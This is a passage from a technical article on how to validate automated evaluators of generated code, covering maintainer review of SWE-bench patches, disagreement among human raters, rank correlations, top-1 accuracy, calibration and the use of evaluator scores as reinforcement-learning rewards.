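Readability is harder to measure automatically. Siddeeq and colleagues compared code style on the 120 CodeAssay tasks that every model had solved under both of their prompts. A style checker found 44.5 violations per 100 lines in Claude Haiku 4.5's code and 16.9 in GPT-4o's. Nearly all of Haiku's were stray spaces, mostly on blank lines. Without stray-space violations, Haiku had 0.6 per 100 lines and GPT-4o had 4.6. No model was best on every measure. For example, GPT-4o passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol but wrote code with fewer branches.

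### Patches that maintainers would turn down

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, consider all of these qualities together. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR concluded that maintainers would not accept about half of the passing patches.

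That estimate already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections must have been minor.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, but they rejected others because they said the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. If the maintainers were right, the test labels for that second group were false passes. The study gave the models only one attempt, with no chance to respond to a review, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

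Newer models may do better on at least one common complaint, that AI patches change too much. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 passing patches from 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines in turn and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the patch still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches. The agents' patches were much longer, but mainly because they added tests and documentation.

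This method can miss the same things as the test labels, since a block can matter for inputs that the tests don't cover. Based on the tests alone, 33% of the developers' code blocks were unneeded. When Goel and colleagues also counted blocks as needed if they changed the program's behaviour in the way the developers had intended, the figure fell to 3%. By that stricter standard, which naturally favours the developers, the agents left more unneeded code than the developers did.

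A model's success rate was also a poor guide to how much unneeded code it left. The Spearman correlation between success rate and the share of needed code was −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified and −0.59 on DeepSWE, where models that passed more often tended to leave more unneeded code.

### Developers' ratings of CoNaLa programs

The main human-rated dataset for code evaluators comes from Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*. They used CoNaLa, a collection of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, most of which need only one line of Python. Five models, including Codex, each answered 472 questions. Sixteen programmers then graded the answers, along with 500 reference solutions, without knowing where each came from:

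| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the problem |
| 1 | Slightly helpful, but writing the solution from scratch is easier |
| 2 | Useful, but needs significant changes |
| 3 | Helpful, and needs only a slight change |
| 4 | Solves the problem |

The scale mostly measures how much work an answer saves. A program with a small bug can get a 3 even though it would fail its tests.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the programmers' combined grade was 59.9 for Codex and 40.1 for the next best model. The two models' BLEU scores were 33.0 and 33.1, despite this large difference in usefulness. To get more comparisons, Evtikhiev and colleagues made artificial models by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They then compared each evaluator's results with the programmers' grades on whether one of two models was better or neither was. The results from ChrF, which counts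 overlapping runs of characters, differed from the programmers' on 8.5% of the pairs, compared with 18.0% for BLEU and 16.5% for CodeBLEU. All the artificial models came from the same five sets of answers, so this is less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

Evtikhiev and colleagues chose not to test how well evaluators score individual programs because they had about 4.5 grades per answer, and earlier research on translation had recommended at least 15 for a stable score. Later papers, including Tong and Zhang's and *MATCH*, correlated evaluators with these grades program by program anyway. Like random label errors, noise in the grades shouldn't change the evaluators' order on average, but it makes small differences between them unreliable.

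### The ranking changes with the reference

Tong and Zhang tested the same evaluators against test results on HumanEval-X and against the programmers' grades on CoNaLa. These are the Kendall coefficients:

| Evaluator | HumanEval-X (tests) | CoNaLa (human grades) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.362 | 0.292 |
| METEOR | 0.357 | 0.412 |
| chrF | 0.328 | 0.457 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.318 | 0.450 |
| RUBY | 0.309 | 0.332 |
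| BLEU | 0.306 | 0.437 |
| ICE-Score with reference | 0.475 | 0.253 |
| ICE-Score, no reference | 0.349 | 0.462 |

CodeBLEU has the highest coefficient of the six token-based metrics on HumanEval-X and the lowest on CoNaLa. Nine of the 15 pairs of these metrics change order between the two datasets. Giving ICE-Score a reference solution raises its coefficient on HumanEval-X but nearly halves it on CoNaLa. Tong and Zhang suggest that language-model judges give too much weight to small differences from the reference when grading usefulness.

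The ranking may have changed for reasons other than the human grades, because the two datasets also have different tasks and different models wrote the programs. CodeBLEU compares structure and data flow, and a single line of code contains little of either. HumanEval-X also covers five programming languages, while CoNaLa covers only one. Separating these explanations would require both tests and human grades for the same programs. The sizes of the coefficients aren't comparable across the columns, because pass/fail labels limit tau-b to about 0.71 for an evaluator with no tied scores, while five-point grades allow higher values.

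### When the raters disagree

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three software-engineering datasets in which several people rated each item. The datasets contain 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program) with six ratings each, and 124 pieces of Java code that nine students rated for readability. Only the students rated code itself, and they agreed least, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and around 0 means chance.

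Researchers usually pool the ratings of each item into a median or mean, measure a judge's agreement with the pooled rating, and compare the result with how well the raters agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge, because pooling cancels some of the individual errors that lower agreement between raters.

Suppose each rating is an item's true quality plus a random error, and any two raters correlate at r. One person's correlation with the average of k others is then

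r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If r is 0.5 and k is 6, this correlation is 0.65. A seventh person rating in the judge's place would therefore correlate with the panel at 0.65. The panel's members correlate with one another at only 0.50, so the seventh person could seem to be a better rater than the other six without being one.

To make the comparison fair, He and colleagues hold out one rater at a time and compare that person's ratings with the median of the others. The table shows the results for GPT-4 on how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, and for Mistral Large on readability. Half of the messages were contested, meaning that their highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

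| Items | Judge and pooled rating | Raters with one another | Held-out person and pooled rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, contested | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge is ahead in every row under the usual comparison. When compared with a held-out person, it is behind in the first and last rows, and its lead on contested messages shrinks from about 0.23 to 0.06, which can't be distinguished from zero.

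Selecting only contested items adds another bias, even when the judge is compared with a held-out person. Because the items are chosen for the raters' disagreement, the raters' measured agreement is bound to be low, while the judge's ratings play no part in the choice. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 when rating whether a summary covered the important content. When He and colleagues replaced the judge with a human rater and selected contested summaries by the other two raters' disagreement, the human "judge" also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

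Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the original judges. They reached only 0.17 to 0.19 on readability. One system, in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52. This was above the held-out person's 0.40, but the result was based on only 124 pieces of code.

People also disagree about correctness. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five matched for only 62.4% of the patches. Automatically generated tests later revealed faults in several patches that earlier reviewers had accepted as correct.

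### Choosing a reference for the judge's task

Test results, despite their errors, are a better reference than human ratings for a judge of correctness. Anyone can rerun a failing test, while a low rating may only reflect one reader's taste. Grades like CoNaLa's also give credit for near misses, so a judge that correctly rejects a program with a one-character bug would disagree with a programmer who gives that program a 3. People still have to decide what an unclear task description requires, which is a narrower question than how good the program is.

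Test labels alone are a poor reference for an automated judge of overall quality, since they count a readable, secure program and a messy, vulnerable one as equal if both pass. Human ratings can separate them. But raters asked about "overall quality" may each weigh speed, style and safety differently, so it helps to ask about each quality separately. It also helps to collect several ratings per program and publish them individually, because readers need them to work out how closely a held-out rater matches the others.

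A researcher can also combine the two references by running the tests first and asking people to rate only the programs that pass. A judge then can't score well just by spotting broken code. Security still needs its own tests, because a reviewer can easily overlook a flaw like Kimi-K3's, which came from the choice of one loader.

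## Which measure suits which use

The right measure of an evaluator depends on what people will do with its scores. Four common uses need different things:

| Use | What the user needs | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting single programs | Few wrong verdicts at one cutoff | False-acceptance and false-rejection rates at that cutoff |
| Choosing the best of several answers | A working program in first place | Top-1 accuracy within each problem |
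| Ranking whole models | The models in the right order | Agreement with the order that test results give |
| Training a model | Scores that separate good programs from bad ones by sensible amounts | AUC within each problem, and calibration |

No single rank correlation can cover all four uses. Rescaling the scores doesn't change Kendall's or Spearman's coefficient, so neither can be used to detect a badly placed cutoff or a misleading scale. Both also average over the whole ordering, which hides what happens in first place, and neither takes into account which model wrote each program.

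### Accepting or rejecting single programs

Evaluator B has a false-acceptance rate of 5% and a false-rejection rate of 20%. Evaluator A has neither rate until someone picks a cutoff. If its scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and its user accepts everything above 80, both rates are zero. If the user accepts everything above 50, A accepts 30 of the 80 failing programs, and only 40% of the programs it accepts pass, compared with 80% for B. A's AUC is 1 with either cutoff. A researcher should therefore choose the cutoff on separate problems, state it, and report both error rates.

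*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) comes close to this. For each of eight judges, it gives the percentages of correct acceptances, correct rejections, false acceptances and false rejections. It also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa alone would be less useful because it depends on the pass rate. B's kappa is 0.75 when 20% of programs pass, but it would be 0.36 if 2% passed and B's two error rates stayed the same.

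The pass rate also determines how far a user can trust an acceptance. These are B's results on 10,000 programs:

| Pass rate | Passing programs accepted | Failing programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |

To get back to 80% at the lowest pass rate, B would have to cut its false-acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

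The problem gets worse if a tool keeps generating programs until the evaluator accepts one. Suppose the model can't solve a task, and B has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong attempt. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that B has accepted a wrong program. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar effect when unit tests filter the programs. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where false passes are more likely.

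### Choosing the best of several answers

Top-1 accuracy suits a coding tool that shows one suggestion, because the top-scoring program has to work and the order of the rest doesn't matter. This measure is the share of problems for which the top-scoring program is correct.

The AUC can be very misleading when an evaluator is used to pick a single program. Suppose five of ten programs for a problem pass the unit tests. One evaluator ranks a failing program first, then the five passing ones, then the other four failing ones. Its AUC is 0.80, but its user gets a broken program. Another evaluator ranks a passing program first, then the five failing ones, then the other four passing ones. Its user gets a working program even though its AUC is only 0.20.

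Top-1 accuracy also has a ceiling, because an evaluator can't pick a correct program if there isn't one. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a small Qwen model made up to 500 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem, and 57% of the problems had no correct program. Even a perfect evaluator could reach a top-1 accuracy of only 43% on these problems. A paper should report this ceiling and the accuracy of a random choice alongside the evaluator's result.

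Ficek and colleagues measured both top-1 accuracy and Spearman's coefficient for 17 models. Some were reward models. The others wrote ten tests for each problem, and the researchers ranked the programs by how many of those tests they passed. These are four of the results on MBPP-R+, a set of 378 short Python problems, where "bottom-1" means ranking the worst program last:

| Model | Method | Top-1 | Bottom-1 | Spearman |
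|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | Reward score | 74.9% | 39.2% | 0.57 |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | Reward score | 75.1% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Written tests | 68.5% | 73.9% | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | Written tests | 79.9% | 80.1% | 0.78 |

AceCodeRM picks the best program more often than Qwen2.5-Coder but has a much lower Spearman coefficient, mainly because it is poor at ordering wrong programs. Its top-1 lead is only about two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. On HE-R+, the matching set built from HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder picked the best program slightly more often (79.1% against 77.4%). The gap in Spearman's coefficient was 0.15 on both sets.

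The way Ficek and colleagues chose the programs makes such a split more likely. They asked GPT-4o for both correct and "somewhat incorrect" solutions, suggesting faults such as ignoring the last element of a list. They then dropped programs that failed completely because of crashes or syntax errors. For each problem, they kept the reference solution and four others, with pass fractions spread evenly.

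Each problem has five programs, exactly one of which passes all the tests, so six of the ten possible pairs compare two failing programs. Spearman's coefficient mostly measures how well an evaluator orders the failing programs. An evaluator that ranks the correct program first and the other four in reverse order has a top-1 accuracy of 100% and a Spearman coefficient of 0. If an evaluator only swaps the best two programs, its top-1 accuracy is 0% and its Spearman coefficient is 0.9.

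The selection also raises the highest possible coefficient. No two programs for a problem have the same pass fraction, so a perfect evaluator gets a Spearman coefficient of 1. With pass/fail labels on the same five programs, it would get only 0.71 if its scores were untied. The wide, even gaps in pass fraction probably make the programs easier to order than those in a natural sample, where many fail in similar ways.

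Evaluators that write tests have a further advantage on Spearman's coefficient because they rank wrong programs by the fraction of tests they pass, as the reference ranking does. Ficek and colleagues suggest that reward models may instead respond to other merits of a wrong program. If so, a reward model's low coefficient could reflect a different way of giving partial credit rather than poor judgment.

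Top-1 accuracy and the Spearman coefficient can also rank two evaluators differently when both write tests. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of working out the expected outputs for generated test inputs. On MBPP-R+, taking a majority vote among general solutions had a higher top-1 accuracy than writing a special program for each input (59.8% against 58.5%) but a lower Spearman coefficient (0.559 against 0.576). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

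### Ranking whole models

Researchers often use an evaluator to compare code-generating models, by averaging its scores for each model's programs or counting how many it accepts. To check the evaluator for this use, they can rank the models by test results and by the evaluator's results, then compute Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings. Ties are rarely a problem here, since two models seldom have exactly the same pass rate.

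An evaluator that is nearly useless on single programs can still rank models well. Suppose it accepts 55% of correct programs and 45% of incorrect ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its Somers' D is only 0.10. But it accepts 53% of the programs from a model that is right 80% of the time and 49% from a model that is right 40% of the time. With enough programs, it ranks the two models correctly.

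A much better evaluator can get the order wrong if its mistakes fall unevenly:

| Model | Correct programs | Evaluator accepts, of correct | Evaluator accepts, of incorrect | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Y | 45% | 90% | 15% | 48.8% |

The evaluator's Somers' D is 0.75 on each model's programs, yet it ranks the worse model first because it is more lenient with Y.

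*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well automated judges rank models on general chat prompts. In the study, 48 judges scored answers from 63 models, and each judge's ranking of the models was compared with one based on human votes. The best judge reached a Kendall coefficient of 0.83. Judges that did better on an existing benchmark of single comparisons were not always better at ranking models, though the two tests also used different prompts.

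Uneven errors can also make the usual correction for a judge's mistakes fail. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge's Somers' D on biology questions was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the weaker model was better. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately for each model. Comparing only Somers' D would miss the leniency towards Y.

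A correlation over a handful of models is weak evidence. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine AI systems. Two judges had a Kendall coefficient of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so the gap between 0.889 and 0.667 comes from four pairs. All five coefficients were within the range that randomly placed mistakes could produce, so it was impossible to tell from the rankings alone whether a judge favoured particular systems.

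The choice of models matters too. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on evaluating search engines, points out that a high correlation over a wide range of systems may not hold for a few strong, closely matched ones. Those are often the systems people want to compare. A code evaluator that will compare leading models should be checked on leading models, without weak ones that any evaluator would rank last.

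The evaluator and the reference must also measure the same quality. In *DevBench*, GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate on the tests, 43.5%, but a judge that scored relevance and helpfulness gave it 6.11 out of 10. The same judge gave 9.22 to Mistral Medium 3.5, which passed less often. Such a judge would be a poor choice for finding the model whose code works most often.

### Giving a training signal

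In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. Developers can use an evaluator's score as the reward when tests are missing, or add it to the test result to distinguish attempts that all pass or all fail. The size of a score can then matter as well as its rank.

An evaluator is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of the programs it scores 0.7 pass. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised a summary of how far a model is from this, the expected calibration error. It sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share that is correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

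ECE = sum over bins of (programs in bin / all programs) × |share passing − average score|

Suppose an evaluator gives 20 programs only two different scores:

| Score | Programs | Passing | Share passing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The calibration error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2, and the AUC is 0.65. Changing the scores to 0.7 and 0.4 brings the calibration error to zero and leaves the AUC at 0.65. Giving every program 0.55, the overall pass rate, also brings the error to zero, but the AUC falls to 0.5. An evaluator can therefore be calibrated without separating passing programs from failing ones, and vice versa.

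Calibration error also depends on the bins. With a single bin for all 20 programs, the original scores would have no calibration error, because the average score and the pass rate are both 0.55. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition leaves the binning method unclear, so a paper should state its bins.

An evaluator can also lose its calibration when the pass rate changes. If B's "yes" becomes a score of 0.8 and its "no" a score of 0.05, B is perfectly calibrated at a 20% pass rate. At a 2% pass rate, a program that scores 0.8 has only a 25% chance of passing.

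Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that two evaluators can be equally good at choosing the best answer but very different as training signals. Their evaluators read the full record of a coding agent's attempt at a SWE-bench task and estimate the probability that it succeeded. The researchers trained two of them on 20,000 attempts each. One learned from several models' attempts at tasks from several sources, with two successes for every failure, and the other from attempts at tasks from one source, with four failures for every success.

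Using the first evaluator to choose among attempts raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 percentage points, and using the second raised it by 4.5. But the first evaluator's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of the second's. When Shum and colleagues used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with the first improved smoothly, while training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed.

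A larger evaluator, SWE-RM, was then built from about 100,000 attempts. A model rewarded with both test results and SWE-RM's scores solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for a model rewarded with test results alone. On tasks in other programming languages, a model trained with SWE-RM's scores alone solved 33.0%, about the same as one trained with tests alone (33.3%). A model trained with a poorly calibrated evaluator solved only 21.0%, even though that evaluator was similarly good at choosing the best answer.

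These experiments don't show that poor calibration caused the failures, because the weaker evaluators also had lower AUCs. Another of Shum and colleagues' experiments separates the two qualities better, though it doesn't include any reinforcement learning. They varied the mix of successes and failures in the evaluator's training data and tested it on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved by the top choice of 32 |
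|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The calibration error more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while the other two measures barely change. The error probably grows because an evaluator trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure, but Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds in about two thirds of its attempts.

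How much this harms training depends on the training method. Shum and colleagues grouped 16 attempts at the same task, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If the evaluator's score is the only reward, adding 0.2 to every score or halving them all makes no difference to training, although either could greatly change the calibration error. Stretching some gaps between scores and shrinking others would still affect training, as would ordering attempts at the same task poorly. Their AUC covers all 16,000 attempts, so it partly measures whether the evaluator can recognise easy tasks. An AUC calculated within each task would suit this use better.

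*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) builds a within-problem check into training. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the training method multiplies the evaluator's influence on the reward by the rank correlation between the evaluator's scores and the test results for those eight attempts. The trained model solved 48.3% of problems on average across six benchmarks. Without this weighting it solved 46.0%, little better than the 45.2% it reached with no evaluator in the reward. A rank correlation can't detect miscalibration, although Cao and He describe the weight as a check on calibration. Their result is better evidence that ordering matters within a problem than that calibration does.

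They also report an AUC of 0.728 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.71 for their evaluator. An AUC of 0.728 is equivalent to a Somers' D of 0.456. With pass/fail labels and untied scores, Spearman's coefficient on the same pool of programs could then be at most about 0.40, so the two figures probably come from different data. The AUC is identical to one that Cao and He give for a separate task, choosing which generated tests to trust.

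### What a validation report should state

Readers can only sort out such discrepancies if a paper explains how it got its figures. Besides the intended use, a validation report should state:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Label rule | Pass/fail labels and pass fractions can favour different evaluators |
| Pass rate, with the number of passing and failing programs | It limits tau-b and Spearman's coefficient, and determines how many accepted programs work |
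| Score scale, with the share of tied pairs and any cutoff | Coarse scores can raise tau-b, and error rates mean nothing without the cutoff |
| Coefficient and tie rule, as a formula or code | Several different formulas share the name "Kendall's tau" |
| Grouping | A pooled coefficient can reward an evaluator for spotting easy problems |
| Number of undefined problems for each evaluator | Leaving them out can reward an evaluator for tying the hard cases |
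| Interval method | Resampling programs one by one makes the interval too narrow |
| Label audit | An evaluator that misses the same bugs as the tests can look better than one that catches them |
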